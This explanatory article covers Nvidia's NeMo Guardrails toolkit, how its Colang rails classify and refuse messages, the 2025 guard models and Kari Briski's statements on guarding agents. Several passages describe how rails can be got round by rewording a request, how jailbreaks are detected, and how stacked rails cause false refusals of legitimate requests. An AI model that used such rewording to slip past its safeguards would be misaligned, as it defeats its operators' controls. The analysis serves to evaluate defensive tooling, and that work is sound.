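# Kari Briski and the 2023 launch of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails

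## What did Nvidia promise businesses in April 2023, and who spoke for it?

NeMo Guardrails is a free, open-source toolkit that lets a business write rules for what a chatbot may say and do. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips that AI systems run on, released it on 25 April 2023. The rules cover things like which subjects the chatbot will discuss, how it answers an insult and which other programs it may call. Nvidia aimed the toolkit at companies that wanted a chatbot for their customers or staff but did not yet trust one.

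Jonathan Cohen, Nvidia's vice president of applied research, made the company's promises in April 2023. Kari Briski, a vice president in charge of Nvidia's AI software products, later became a public advocate of NeMo Guardrails.

### Why businesses held back

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies by predicting likely words. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had opened to the public a few months before the NeMo Guardrails launch, runs on one. The resulting prose is fluent and often right, but the process doesn't check whether it is true. When a model presents a false statement as fact, practitioners call it a hallucination. Typical examples are nonexistent books and academic references, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia NeMo Guardrails addresses trust concerns with AI bots*.

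The other problem is that a model trained on text about nearly everything can write about nearly any subject. A shop's assistant built on it may discuss a competitor's products or the manager's salary unless something stops it.

Both faults were public knowledge by early 2023. Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in its first public demonstration, as Engadget recalled in its report on the NeMo Guardrails launch. In February Microsoft limited users of its Bing chatbot to five questions a session, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Releases Software Tools for AI Chatbots to Curb Unwanted Responses* (2023), after the New York Times had described unsettling replies in long conversations. The limit also shortened harmless conversations, so a company that wanted a chatbot to deal with its customers could hardly copy it.

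It is harder to say how far such worries were holding back large companies, but KPMG (2023), the accounting and consulting firm, had just surveyed 225 US executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, in the last two weeks of March. *Executives know the generative A.I. boom is a big deal* (Kahn, 2023), a Fortune newsletter published on launch day, reported the results alongside Nvidia's release. According to Kahn, 60% of the executives were probably still two years from their first generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or code. About 90% had "moderate to highly significant" concerns about the risks, and only 6% thought their company had a mature programme of AI governance, with settled rules and responsibilities for using AI.

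KPMG's own figures differ slightly. The firm described the 60% as "a year or two" away and put the share with mature governance at 5%. The 6% is the share of companies with a dedicated team for assessing and reducing risk. KPMG's full report, *Generative AI* (2023), covers 300 executives, including 75 from outside the United States, and 92% of them rated their concerns about risk as moderate to high. Kahn's account still largely holds, since nearly all the executives were worried about risk but very few of their companies had prepared for it.

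However, KPMG also asked the 300 executives to rank the barriers to adopting generative AI, and gave first choices the most weight. Lack of skilled staff, cost and the lack of a clear business case scored 13% each, while risk and privacy threats scored 8%. The systems' inability to do simple tasks and give accurate results came last of twelve barriers, at 2%. Only 9% of these companies had a generative AI system in place, so most had yet to see one hallucinate in front of a customer and may have underrated the problem. Even so, the survey only weakly supports the idea that a safety tool alone would get businesses to adopt the technology.

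### What Nvidia promised

A guardrail, or rail, is a rule or check between the user and the model that limits what an application says or does. Nvidia's technical post on the launch compared it to the barriers that mark the width of a highway and keep vehicles from leaving it. The software can check the user's message before the model receives it and the model's reply before the user sees it. If the reply fails, the software can send it back to the same model or a different one for another attempt, according to AIwire's *Nvidia’s AI Safety Tool Protects Against Bot Hallucinations*. Developers write the rules in Colang, a language Nvidia made for the purpose.

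Cohen, in *Right on Track*, the launch announcement on Nvidia's blog, offered businesses three kinds of rail.

A topical rail keeps a conversation on the subjects the business has chosen. Cohen's example was a customer service assistant that declines to answer questions about the weather. Nvidia gave Kahn a higher-stakes example of a chatbot that answers employees' questions about personnel matters but refuses any that touch confidential information, such as how many employees have taken parental leave. A topical rail can therefore protect confidential information by limiting what the chatbot discusses, but whether the chatbot should have access to that information is a separate decision.

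A safety rail is meant to stop false, toxic or otherwise inappropriate replies. Cohen wrote that such rails can filter out unwanted language and make the application refer only to credible sources. The Next Platform's *Keeping Large Language Models From Running Off The Rails* reports that Cohen also told reporters and analysts how to check for hallucinations. The simplest way is to show another language model the answer and the data behind it, and ask whether the answer is accurate. If the check fails, the chatbot can reply that it does not know. Cohen added that a model trained only for fact-checking could do this better than a general one, and perhaps more cheaply. But the checker is also a language model and can make mistakes, so this kind of safety rail makes false answers less likely without ruling them out.

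A security rail limits which outside programs an application may call and what it may run. Cohen's announcement described rails that let an application connect only to third-party software known to be safe. At a press briefing, he explained that a developer can confine the model to a list of approved programs. A chatbot that only talks can embarrass its owner, but the danger grows when businesses connect it to their other systems, because attackers can then target its ability to run code or query a database. In Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia sets up Guardrails to keep Generative AI on track*, Cohen advised monitoring the requests sent to any model that can take actions.

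The three categories are not clearly separated. Nvidia's technical post put attempts to trick a model into inappropriate answers under safety, while SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) put such attempts, known as jailbreaks, under security.

Cohen also wrote that Nvidia had designed the toolkit to work with all LLMs, including ChatGPT. The company promised that virtually any software developer could use it, without being a machine-learning expert or a data scientist, because adding a rule took only "a few lines of code".

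Cohen qualified both when TechCrunch asked. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia Releases a Toolkit To Make Text-Generating AI 'Safer'*, he said by email that the toolkit works best with models that are good at following instructions, such as ChatGPT, and with applications built on LangChain, a popular open-source kit for connecting language models to other software. TechCrunch noted that this ruled out some of the open-source models then available. Cohen also said that developers set the limits and may make them too broad or too narrow. This second reservation is important because even when a rule takes only three lines to write, the customer still has to foresee the conversation it is for.

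At the briefing that The Next Platform covered, someone asked Cohen why a developer should add rules at all when they can train the model itself to behave. He agreed that training can work, but argued for adding rails on top of the trained model as another check, one that the business can write out explicitly and change whenever it likes. The argument is strongest for a company that rents its model from a supplier such as OpenAI and has little say in how the supplier trains it.

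Cohen acknowledged in the announcement that building good guardrails is a "hard problem" that will need much continuing research as AI develops. He gave this as a reason for making the code open, so that outside developers could help improve it. He told TechCrunch that Nvidia had worked on the underlying system for many years but had realised only about a year before the launch that it suited models like the one behind ChatGPT.

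Cohen made a bolder claim to SiliconANGLE that week than he did at the media briefing Fierce Sensors attended. He told SiliconANGLE that companies find language models difficult to use if they fear what the models might say, and added: "The guardrails system solves that problem." At the briefing he said "we don't think that we've solved any one of these problems", and presented the toolkit as a place to collect the best current techniques and add better ones as they appear. A charitable reading reconciles the two remarks by taking the first to be about companies' fear and the second about accuracy, safety and security themselves, but a company has good reason to lose its fear only if the rails work. The modest remark better reflects what Nvidia could show in April 2023. In the announcement, Cohen gave no figures on how often the rails worked. The customers he described there, a South Korean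 mobile operator and a research team in Sweden, had used NeMo, Nvidia's wider software for building language models, and he did not say that either had tried the rails.

### What Nvidia stood to gain

Nvidia gave the toolkit away, but it had a clear interest in businesses using more AI. Its main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, the chip that companies buy by the thousand to train and run language models. Analysts put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 95%, according to CNBC's *Nvidia has a new way to prevent AI chatbots from ‘hallucinating’* (2023). Kahn inferred that worries about risk were holding back adoption, which might in turn slow GPU sales. Cohen's stated aim was to help language models develop in a "safe, effective and useful manner", which is compatible with Nvidia's commercial interest.

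Nvidia was also building the toolkit into NeMo, which it sold directly to businesses. Much of NeMo was already free to download, but businesses could buy it as a supported package within NVIDIA AI Enterprise or rent it as an online service through AI Foundations, a family of cloud services that Nvidia had introduced around its spring conference that year. Kahn described the rented service as part of the company's first attempt to sell AI models and services straight to customers. TechCrunch remarked that any company could use the free version but that Nvidia would surely prefer them to pay for the hosted one.

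The free version did not require Nvidia's hardware. AIwire reported that the part that interprets the rules runs on ordinary processors and does not need CUDA, the proprietary software that ties most of Nvidia's programs to its chips. Nvidia therefore benefited only indirectly, if companies deployed chatbots they would otherwise have put off.

Some rails call additional language models to check the first one's output, and Cohen admitted to Kahn that the toolkit could make an application more expensive to run, depending on the rails. The extra computing was not a problem for Nvidia, which sells computing. But the executives in KPMG's survey had named cost as one of their main obstacles, and they could end up paying more to address a concern they had ranked lower.

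### Who spoke for Nvidia

Cohen signed the announcement, demonstrated the three kinds of rail to the press and answered follow-up questions from TechCrunch and Fortune. According to an older Nvidia biography, he led development of the company's speech and language tools, including NeMo, after eight years in engineering and research posts at Nvidia and three at Apple. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, October 2023), the research paper on the toolkit, lists Cohen but not Briski among its five authors.

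Two people from outside Nvidia endorsed the toolkit in the announcement. Harrison Chase, the creator of LangChain, said its users could easily add the rails to their applications, and Reid Robinson of Zapier, a firm that automates office tasks, praised Nvidia's approach to safety. Both had products that worked alongside the toolkit, so neither was disinterested. The following month, another Nvidia executive, Manuvir Das, explained the need for guardrails in an interview with SiliconANGLE (2023).

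Briski joined Nvidia from IBM in 2016. According to her biography on the company's blog, she has more than 25 years of experience in software development, including 20 leading the management of technology products. In October 2022 Nvidia listed her as vice president of product management for its AI and high-performance computing software development kits, the tools programmers use to build applications on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gave her nearly the same title in September 2023, so she almost certainly held the post when the toolkit came out. She later became vice president of generative AI software for enterprise, a job Nvidia describes as overseeing strategy, roadmaps and requirements for AI software and services. A product manager of that rank helps decide what the company builds and for whom, but there is no record of how much of that work Briski did on the first release of NeMo Guardrails.

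In September 2023, Briski was due to give a session on AI in business at Oracle CloudWorld, the software company Oracle's conference in Las Vegas. She also appeared there on Oracle's channel with Greg Pavlic, an Oracle executive. Oracle described the interview as a discussion of what companies should do to get value from AI. No 2023 remark by Briski about guardrails has come to light.

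## How does a programmable rail work, and what does it fix in advance?

A programmable rail is a rule that the application's developer writes to act while the application runs, without retraining the model. In NeMo Guardrails, developers write these rules in Colang, which Rebedea and colleagues describe as a mix of English and the programming language Python. A Colang rule can fix the chatbot's reply word for word, but a language model decides what each message means, so the rule can't fix in advance which messages will trigger it.

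### What a Colang script contains

Colang rules apply to the meaning of a message, because no business can list every sentence that its customers or staff might type. The software records that meaning as a canonical form, a short standard paraphrase such as "express greeting". The developer gives each canonical form a few sample messages, such as "Hi", "Hello!" and "Hey there!" for the greeting in Nvidia's launch post. A flow is a script that sets out what the bot does after a given canonical form.

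One of Nvidia's launch examples was a human-resources chatbot that must not discuss the company's finances. A script for it could look like this (the syntax is Nvidia's, the wording invented):

```
define user ask about company finances
  "What is our operating income this year?"
  "How much revenue did we make last quarter?"
  "Is the company profitable?"
```

define bot decline finance question
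  "I can't discuss company finances. Please contact the HR team."

define flow finances
  user ask about company finances
  bot decline finance question
```

The first block names a canonical form and gives three sample messages for it. The second fixes the words of the refusal, and the last three lines are the rule. According to Nvidia's current tutorial *Core Colang Concepts*, the bot learns what the canonical form means from the sample messages, so a message can match without repeating any of them.

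Older chatbot software sorted each message into one of a fixed set of categories, called intents, and chose its reply from another fixed set. Rebedea and colleagues considered such systems rigid and laborious to maintain. In NeMo Guardrails, the language model writes the canonical form and can write one that the developer never defined. This lets the chatbot handle subjects nobody planned for. The drawback is that a message may get a canonical form that no rule mentions.

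### One message in four steps

Nvidia's launch post divided the process into four steps.

The first step is to paraphrase the message into a canonical form. A small language model turns the message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software finds the sample messages with the most similar vectors. According to Nvidia's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the software puts the five closest into a prompt, along with general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far. The LLM then writes a canonical form for the new message. Ordinary code organises the process, but the two models determine the canonical form. Rebedea and colleagues set the LLM to give its most probable answer at this step, which makes the paraphrase more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate.

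Next, the software matches or generates a flow. Ordinary code checks whether the developer has written a flow for that canonical form. If so, that flow takes precedence, because flows have a default priority of 1 and the built-in instruction to ask the LLM has a priority of 0.9. If not, the software finds the five most relevant flows and prompts the LLM to generate the next step. Rebedea and colleagues gave the example of a travel chatbot with a flow for booking bus tickets. When a customer wants a flight, the LLM should generate a similar flow by itself.

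The third step is to decide the next action. If a flow matches, code reads the action from the script. The action may be a reply or a task, such as sending a calculation to another program. After a task, the code returns to the script for the next line. If no flow matches, the bot follows the LLM's prediction. The later documentation describes this step and the previous one as a single stage.

Finally, the software produces the reply. If the developer has supplied the wording, the bot uses it exactly, or picks one version at random if there are several. Otherwise the LLM writes the reply, with similar sample replies and any relevant passages from the company's documents in its prompt. Rebedea and colleagues allowed more randomness when the LLM writes the reply, so the same question can get differently worded answers.

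A developer can therefore take the LLM out of every step except the first.

### The human-resources chatbot

CNBC's launch report described the human-resources chatbot as built on ChatGPT, with rails against questions about the company's financial performance and against access to other employees' private data. In *NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails*, Miessler (2023) described watching Nvidia demonstrate a similar case at a conference in San Francisco. The speaker asked something like "What is the company's operating income for this year?", and the chatbot first gave a reply that the company wouldn't have wanted. The speaker took a few seconds to add a rule and asked again, and the chatbot referred the question to HR.

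Miessler called the new answer "LLM-manicured". The rule in the demonstration seems to have fixed the decision to refuse and left the wording to the model.

The script above would also fix the wording in advance. The table shows how the script would handle two invented questions. The first closely resembles a sample message, while the second is about bonuses but touches on the company's results.

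| Step | "What's our operating income for the year?" | "Are we doing well enough for a decent bonus?" |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The LLM writes "ask about company finances" | The LLM writes "ask about bonuses" |
| Flow | Code finds the finances flow | Code finds no matching flow, so the LLM takes over |
| Next action | Code reads the refusal from the script | The LLM predicts that the bot should answer |
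| Reply | The bot gives the developer's sentence | The LLM writes an answer |

The employee who asks about the bonus is not trying to trick anyone, and "ask about bonuses" is a reasonable paraphrase of the question. A human-resources chatbot should answer questions about bonuses. But a full answer depends on how much money the company made, and if the chatbot can read a document with the financial results, it may quote them without triggering the finance rule.

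A miss does not always lead to a leak. The chatbot may have no financial data, the LLM may decline on its own, or a separate check on the reply may catch the figure. The developer can also add the bonus question to the sample messages, which should catch that wording and probably similar ones. But someone has to notice the miss first, and to the employee it looks like a normal, helpful answer.

A message containing two questions causes similar trouble. According to the tutorial, the software keeps only the first line the LLM writes at the paraphrasing step. The message "When do bonuses arrive, and how much profit are they based on?" therefore gets a single canonical form, which may reflect only the harmless half.

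### Is the outcome "hard coded"?

Cohen went further in CNBC's report, saying that a developer could script a response to any chosen topic and the bot would give it "no matter what". He said developers didn't need to trust a language model to follow instructions, because the outcome was "hard coded in the execution logic".

Cohen was right about what happens after a rule fires. A developer who writes "do not discuss finances" in the model's instructions relies on the model to follow them in every conversation. When a flow matches and its reply is fixed, the model can't break the rule. This is an improvement, and it also makes the rule easy to inspect, since anyone can read the script and see what the bot will do.

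However, "no matter what" also depends on recognising that someone is talking about the topic, and a language model does this statistically. Suppose employees ask 100 off-limits questions and the chatbot recognises 95 of them (both numbers are invented). A rule that always works once triggered will still miss the other five, so the overall success rate is 95%, and improving the rule's execution can't raise it.

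A determined employee could do better than the average by rewording a request several times. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of slipping past, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that catches one rewording will often catch the next. But an employee who finds a wording that works can reuse it and pass it on.

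A rail can also block a legitimate request by mistake, which is called a false refusal. If the LLM classifies a question about income protection insurance as one about company finances, the code will refuse it as reliably as it would a real question about company finances.

In *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a position paper that reviews three open-source toolkits, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) identify the search for similar sample messages as the weak point of Nvidia's toolkit. They write that its effectiveness is "closely tied to the performance of the KNN method" (k-nearest neighbours), which finds the stored examples closest to a new one. They also class the toolkit among systems that are essentially learned models with symbols as input and output. They place a rival, Guardrails AI, among systems in which a conventional program controls the process and calls on learned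 models for help.

This fits the design, although the search alone doesn't determine the canonical form. It selects the examples that the LLM reads, and a capable LLM can still name the right form after reading poor examples. Rebedea and colleagues found that each canonical form needed at least three sample messages for good performance, so the examples do matter. Dong and colleagues complained that the toolkits they reviewed supplied basic infrastructure without comprehensive studies of whether and how developers could build a satisfactory guardrail with it.

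Even the code fixed in advance has had faults. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 list a correction to content-safety checks, which had passed content when the software couldn't read the verdict. In the same release, Nvidia stopped one of its checking services from silently reporting a pass when the requested checks couldn't run.

Cohen made a more defensible claim to AIwire, saying that Nvidia had made the system programmable so that developers have "total control over what this logic is". Developers control the logic but have much less control over which messages reach it.

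### Checks by a model and checks by code

A developer can avoid the recognition problem by writing a flow that applies to every message, whatever its canonical form. Rebedea and colleagues did this for attempts to trick the model. Their flow checks each message, and if the check fails, the bot withdraws its answer and tells the user why. The code guarantees that the check runs, but the result can be wrong because an LLM decides, yes or no, whether the message would make a language model break its rules.

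The fact-checking rail that Cohen described at the launch has the same limit, because a model checks either its own answer or another model's. Even a correct verdict shows only that the answer agrees with the evidence the software supplied, so if the employee handbook is out of date, an out-of-date answer will pass.

For questions with no passage to check against, Rebedea and colleagues had the LLM answer several times, then prompted it to check whether the answers agreed. This can catch invented facts, which tend to vary between answers, but it will miss an error that the model makes consistently.

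Ordinary code, by contrast, can enforce a list of allowed outside programs. Cohen described such a list at the launch, and the current software has a strict version. According to Nvidia's *Tool Calling*, code checks that each program the model requests is one the developer has declared, and that the request has the required form. If the model requests an undeclared program called "delete_database", the code blocks the request. The code does this without calling a language model, and it also blocks any request it can't read.

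For the human-resources chatbot, this list could be more useful than the finance rule. If the list includes a leave calculator but not the finance database, the chatbot can't fetch the operating income from that database, however the employee words the question. The developer only has to decide which programs the chatbot needs.

Checking a program against an allowed list doesn't establish whether the model has a good reason to use it, and this particular check doesn't look for unsafe content in what the program sends back. It also doesn't help if the financial results are already in a document that the chatbot reads. Nvidia labels the engine that runs these checks experimental, and developers have to switch it on. By default, a misspelt rule name can switch the checks off with only a warning in the log. Developers can choose a setting that stops the application instead, which seems better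 for anything important.

### How rails differ from training on human feedback

Developers usually control a language model's behaviour by training it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, and developers use the ratings to train it towards replies that people prefer. Rebedea and colleagues call the resulting behaviours embedded rails. A business can't easily change them while the application runs, and each new one needs a large set of rated examples. A programmable rail needs only a few lines of script, which the business can edit within hours.

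In its launch post, Nvidia called the two approaches "highly complementary". For example, general training will not teach a model that this company doesn't want its human-resources chatbot to discuss operating income, since other companies use the same model to analyse their accounts. A developer can easily write a flow for that rule, but not for every dangerous or abusive request, and a trained model will refuse many that nobody thought of.

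Rebedea and colleagues advised developers to avoid relying on the toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety. They described its example rails as demonstrations of how to build rails, which developers should customise and strengthen before use.

The two approaches are also less independent than the word "complementary" suggests. Rebedea and colleagues designed their checks on messages and replies for a "powerful, well-aligned LLM", meaning one that is already well trained. If the same model writes and checks an answer, a gap in its training can affect both the answer and the check.

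### Extra cost and delay, and what has changed since 2023

Most rails add calls to a language model, and each call takes time and money. Rebedea and colleagues say the full process costs about three times as much and takes about three times as long as simply asking the model for a reply. The software has to make the calls one at a time because the next action depends on the canonical form and the reply depends on the next action.

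In Nvidia's current tutorial, a greeting that matches a flow with fixed replies takes one call and 0.48 seconds. The question "What is the capital of France?", which no flow covers, takes three calls and 1.79 seconds. The finance refusal would also need only one call, so the extra calls and delay mainly affect ordinary questions that the business is happy to answer. If an LLM also checks the message and the reply, these questions take five calls.

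Nvidia now offers two ways to reduce this, both off by default. Nvidia's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* lists an option to obtain the canonical form, next step and reply in a single call, and another to choose the canonical form by vector similarity alone, without the LLM. The second option takes less computation, but recognition then depends entirely on the similarity search that Dong and colleagues identified as critical. The developer can set a minimum similarity and a canonical form to fall back on when nothing is close enough.

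The larger change is a second engine, called IORails, which Nvidia introduced in version 0.21.0. It checks messages, replies and requests to outside programs without running Colang conversations. Nvidia's *Engine Feature Support* explains that IORails can run several checks at once and let the model start writing before the checks on the user's message finish. If the message fails a check, the software discards the unfinished reply. Starting early shortens the wait for permitted questions, but the business may still pay for the discarded text.

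Nvidia says on its current product page that running up to five checks in parallel on graphics processors adds about half a second of delay. That figure is for the specialised guard models Nvidia released in 2025, so it doesn't replace the threefold estimate for the full Colang process. The checks also use computing capacity. Nvidia measured a drop in output of about 13%, from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, as it added guard models.

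According to Nvidia's *Rail Engine Support*, the toolkit now has 36 built-in rails, and the new engine can run most of their checks. Many developers can therefore use NeMo Guardrails without writing a flow. Nvidia built the first version on LangChain, which is now optional.

Colang has changed more slowly. Nvidia has rewritten it as Colang 2.0, which can run several flows at once, but the *Colang Guide* still lists the new version as a beta and the original as the default. A conversation rule like the one about company finances still needs the older engine, and by default an LLM still determines whether the rule applies.

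## What has Kari Briski said about guardrails?

Briski made her main public case for guardrails on 16 January 2025, when Nvidia released three small models that check the text going into and out of AI agents. In an AI agent, a language model takes actions, such as searching files or calling other software, to complete a task. Briski, then vice president for enterprise AI models, software and services, wrote the announcement and briefed the press. She argued that an agent needs guardrails throughout and small specialised models can provide them without slowing it down much.

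Briski seems to have first addressed guardrails publicly in January 2025. Her author page on Nvidia's blog lists nine posts, and only that month's announcement mentions safeguards in its title. The earlier ones are mostly about new language models and services for customising them.

### Her argument for guarding every call

Briski's starting point was that several models may work on an answer even when the customer sees only one assistant. At the briefing, VentureBeat reported, she gave the example of a retail customer-service agent with at least three parts: a model that reasons about the request, a part that retrieves relevant documents, and an assistant that deals with the customer. She told the podcast *Pioneers of AI* that getting an answer already meant "hitting at least a dozen LLMs" (Masters of Scale, 2025). That can't be true of every chatbot, since an ordinary question in Nvidia's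 own NeMo Guardrails tutorial takes three LLM calls, but it may well be true of a complicated agent.

She concluded from this that a business has to "guardrail each one" of these interactions. She told reporters that the task was now protecting a total system, not just "guard-railing a model."

The position of a guardrail affects what it can catch. In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether it still sells a certain drill, and the retrieval step returns the product page along with an internal note on what the shop pays its supplier. A check on the customer's message finds nothing wrong, because the question is harmless. A check on the final answer might catch the supplier's price, but it is the last chance to do so. A guardrail on the retrieval step could remove the note before the assistant reads it.

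"Each one" is still probably too strong. A model that only decides which department should get a message has less opportunity to do harm than one that writes to the customer. Adding guardrails also makes false refusals more likely. If each of twelve guardrails wrongly stopped 1% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes were independent, together they would stop about 11%. Briski did not discuss false refusals in the announcement.

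In Nvidia's announcement, Briski wrote that a "one-size-fits-all approach" doesn't properly secure complex agent systems, and that developers can use several specialised models to cover the gaps left by a single general policy. She gave no example of a gap, but one would be a shop's assistant recommending a competitor, which a general policy against hateful or dangerous text wouldn't prevent. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases microservices to safeguard AI agents* (2025) made a similar point about long conversations, in which a company's chatbot can drift into discussing rock stars or competing products.

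Running several guardrails on every call could make an agent very slow. Briski told reporters that people worried about delay because they had initially used larger language models as guardrails. Nvidia had done the same, since Rebedea and colleagues had designed the toolkit's original checks for a powerful general model. Briski proposed using small models, which respond faster and can run on modest hardware in places such as hospitals and warehouses.

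Briski explained the drawback of small models more clearly in the podcast interview on Masters of Scale's website than in the announcement. She said a small model made from a larger one might have 90% of its accuracy and three times its throughput, which suits situations where some loss of accuracy is acceptable. When accuracy is essential, she would send the request to the largest model. She also named classification as a job for small models. Guardrails mostly do classification, because they have to decide whether a message is allowed.

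She was talking about small models in general, so the 90% is not a measurement of Nvidia's guard models, but the same trade-off applies to them. A business can tolerate a topic guardrail that sometimes lets through a chat about music, but it may not accept the same error rate from one that protects customers' addresses.

### The three guard models

Nvidia packaged each guard model as a microservice, a small, separate program that an application calls to do one job. The company sells its microservices under the name NIM.

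The content safety model is meant to stop biased or harmful output. Nvidia trained it on its Aegis Content Safety Dataset of more than 35,000 samples, which people had labelled for safety problems and jailbreak attempts. The topic control model keeps a conversation on approved subjects. The jailbreak detection model looks for attempts to get around an AI system's restrictions. According to VentureBeat, its training data included 17,000 known successful jailbreaks.

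Briski called Aegis one of the highest-quality human-annotated sources of its kind, but she didn't compare it with any others. She wrote that it was already public on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, while SiliconANGLE reported that it would become public later in the year. Publication lets outsiders check what people labelled as unsafe and decide whether they agree with the labels.

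The two totals don't show how well the models work. Past successful jailbreaks are useful training material, but attackers invent new ones, and 17,000 variations on a few tricks would teach a model less than a smaller, more varied set. The 17,000 figure also covers only attacks, and a detector must learn what harmless messages look like or it will block too many of them.

In the announcement, Briski recommended that developers look for failures themselves with Garak, an open-source program from Nvidia's researchers that generates test cases for weaknesses such as data leaks and jailbreaks. This was sensible advice, because a business's policies and customers may differ a lot from those in Nvidia's tests.

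### What does "50% better protection" mean?

The best-known claim from the January release is that guardrails improve protection by 50% while adding about half a second of delay. VentureBeat attributed it to Nvidia's "early testing" and did not quote Briski as saying it. It doesn't appear in the announcement she wrote.

On its product page for NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia says it measured "policy compliance", apparently the share of responses that followed the rules, with up to five guardrails running in parallel. It reports that compliance rose by a factor of 1.5, which it equates with about 50% better protection. Elsewhere on the page, it gives the improvement as both "up to 1.4x" and "over 1.4x", which treat 1.4 as a maximum and a minimum respectively. Neither quite matches 1.5, though the figures may be different roundings of one result.

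A larger problem is that the page has no starting rate. The natural comparison is with the same system without guardrails, but Nvidia doesn't say so there or identify the test questions or policies. The table shows what the two factors would mean for three invented starting rates.

| Compliance without guardrails | After a 1.4x improvement | After a 1.5x improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 60% |
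| 60% | 84% | 90% |
| 65% | 91% | 97.5% |

After a 1.5x improvement, four in ten responses still break the rules in the first row, compared with one in forty in the last. A business would probably reject the first system and might accept the last, although both have "50% better protection".

Compliance can't exceed 100%, so a 1.5x improvement means that at least a third of the responses in Nvidia's test broke a policy before the guardrails were added. That would be very high for ordinary customer conversations, which suggests that the test contained many deliberate attacks or off-limits questions. Such a test is a reasonable way to measure a guardrail, but the result doesn't show how much a shop's everyday service would improve. A compliance rate may also miss false refusals, because a chatbot that refused every request would break very few rules.

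Briski stressed that low delay is important because an agent system may contain several agents. If the half-second delay applies to each guarded call, and the calls run one after another, her three-part retail agent would take an extra 1.5 seconds and a chain of twelve calls would take an extra six. Developers can reduce this by running calls at the same time or by using fewer checks on less risky calls, though using fewer checks means giving up some of the coverage she recommended.

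In January 2025, a licence to Nvidia AI Enterprise, the company's supported software package, cost $4,500 per GPU per year. Developers could try the models free. A business that needed eight GPUs would pay $36,000 a year, plus the cost of the hardware. Because Nvidia charged per GPU rather than per message, the cost of guarding a conversation depended heavily on how busy the GPUs were. A small firm whose GPU was idle most of the night might pay more per conversation than a large retailer that could spread the fee over millions of them.

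### What she kept from the 2023 launch, and what changed

Much of Briski's case resembles the one Jonathan Cohen made when he presented the toolkit in 2023. Topic control does the same job as his topical rails, and content safety covers the toxic replies he wanted safety rails to stop. The open-source toolkit still coordinates the checks.

The main technical change is that each of the 2025 models comes already trained for one kind of judgement, replacing a general language model that worked from the developer's samples. Developers no longer have to think of sample jailbreaks, though a trained model can still misjudge a message.

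None of the three new models is specifically designed to check whether an answer is true, though businesses could still do that with the toolkit's existing fact-checking rails. In the announcement, Nils Schanz, an executive at Cerence AI, which makes voice assistants for cars, nevertheless said that NeMo Guardrails helped the company provide "hallucination-free responses". Schanz offered no measurement, and nothing in the description of the three models supports such an absolute claim.

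The announcement had better evidence of use than Cohen had in 2023, when he could not show real customers for the rails. Lowe's, the American home-improvement chain, said it had recently deployed NeMo Guardrails to keep its AI-generated answers relevant and appropriate, and the software company Amdocs was adding it to its own AI platform. But they too gave no figures for errors before and after.

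Briski was also less cautious than Cohen, who said at his press briefing that Nvidia had not solved any of these problems. She wrote that the toolkit and microservices let businesses deploy AI "at scale without compromising on safety or performance". Nvidia's own half-second figure shows some compromise on performance, even if many customers would hardly notice it.

Nvidia's commercial interest had become more direct, too. The original rule interpreter ran on ordinary processors, but Nvidia optimised the new microservices for its GPUs and licensed them by the GPU. In the podcast interview that Masters of Scale published, Briski said that systems with dozens of models would need accelerated computing, meaning chips like Nvidia's, to respond quickly enough. Her argument for guarding every call is therefore also an argument for buying more of Nvidia's products. It may still be right, but customers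 have reason to ask which calls need a guardrail.

The products she announced also didn't fully match the problem she described. Agents worry businesses because they take actions, such as changing an order or opening a file. All three guard models judge text, and none did the job of Cohen's security rails. The toolkit could still restrict which programs an agent called, but Briski's January case was mostly about the text agents produce.

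### Her statements in 2026

By 2026 Briski was vice president of generative AI software for enterprise. In Stack Overflow's *Even the chip makers are making LLMs*, a podcast interview from early that year, she talked mainly about Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, and did not discuss guardrails. She did connect openness with control, saying that companies that rent a model through an outside service have the supplier "deciding for them" and can't audit or govern the model themselves. Nvidia publishes Nemotron's training data as well as the model, so customers can inspect the data and use it to build their own versions. She added that an open model gets a worldwide "red team", people who test it for faults and report them for the next release.

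Cohen had addressed the same worry about rented models by adding guardrails, while Briski's answer here was to give the business a model it can examine and retrain. The two approaches are compatible, but Briski's requires far more from the customer. Many companies can write a rule about refunds, but few have the staff to inspect a language model's training data. An open model also helps attackers, who can practise on their own copy.

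Briski discussed safeguards again in March 2026, at a press briefing before Nvidia's annual developer conference. Nvidia was about to announce NemoClaw, a package that adds security controls to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can operate a user's computer. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community*, Briski said the language model is "just a piece of the agent". She described agents that start other agents and read local files, and said they need to run code in secure sandboxes, isolated areas where a program can't damage the computer it runs on.

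This filled much of the gap in her 2025 case. NemoClaw's main component, OpenShell, restricts an agent's access to files and networks. The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw* (2026) explains that a developer can let an agent connect to one approved online service and block all other connections. Like the toolkit's list of allowed programs, this block works regardless of what a message means, but an agent with permission to send email could still send the wrong email.

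The Next Web reported that Briski described OpenShell as the missing layer that gives agents the access they need while enforcing security, network and privacy guardrails. GamesBeat printed nearly the same sentence without attributing it to her, so the wording probably came from Nvidia's prepared material. "Guardrail" here means a limit on what an agent can access, which is closer to Cohen's security rails than to the three models from January 2025.

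Briski called the agent OpenClaw "likely the single most important software release in history", although earlier versions had well-documented weaknesses, including unrestricted access to files. Nvidia described NemoClaw as an early test version and warned developers to expect rough edges. Technology analysts at Futurum Research thought NemoClaw dealt well with agents already in use, but advised businesses not to treat it as complete governance, because they also have to build security into an agent as they develop it.

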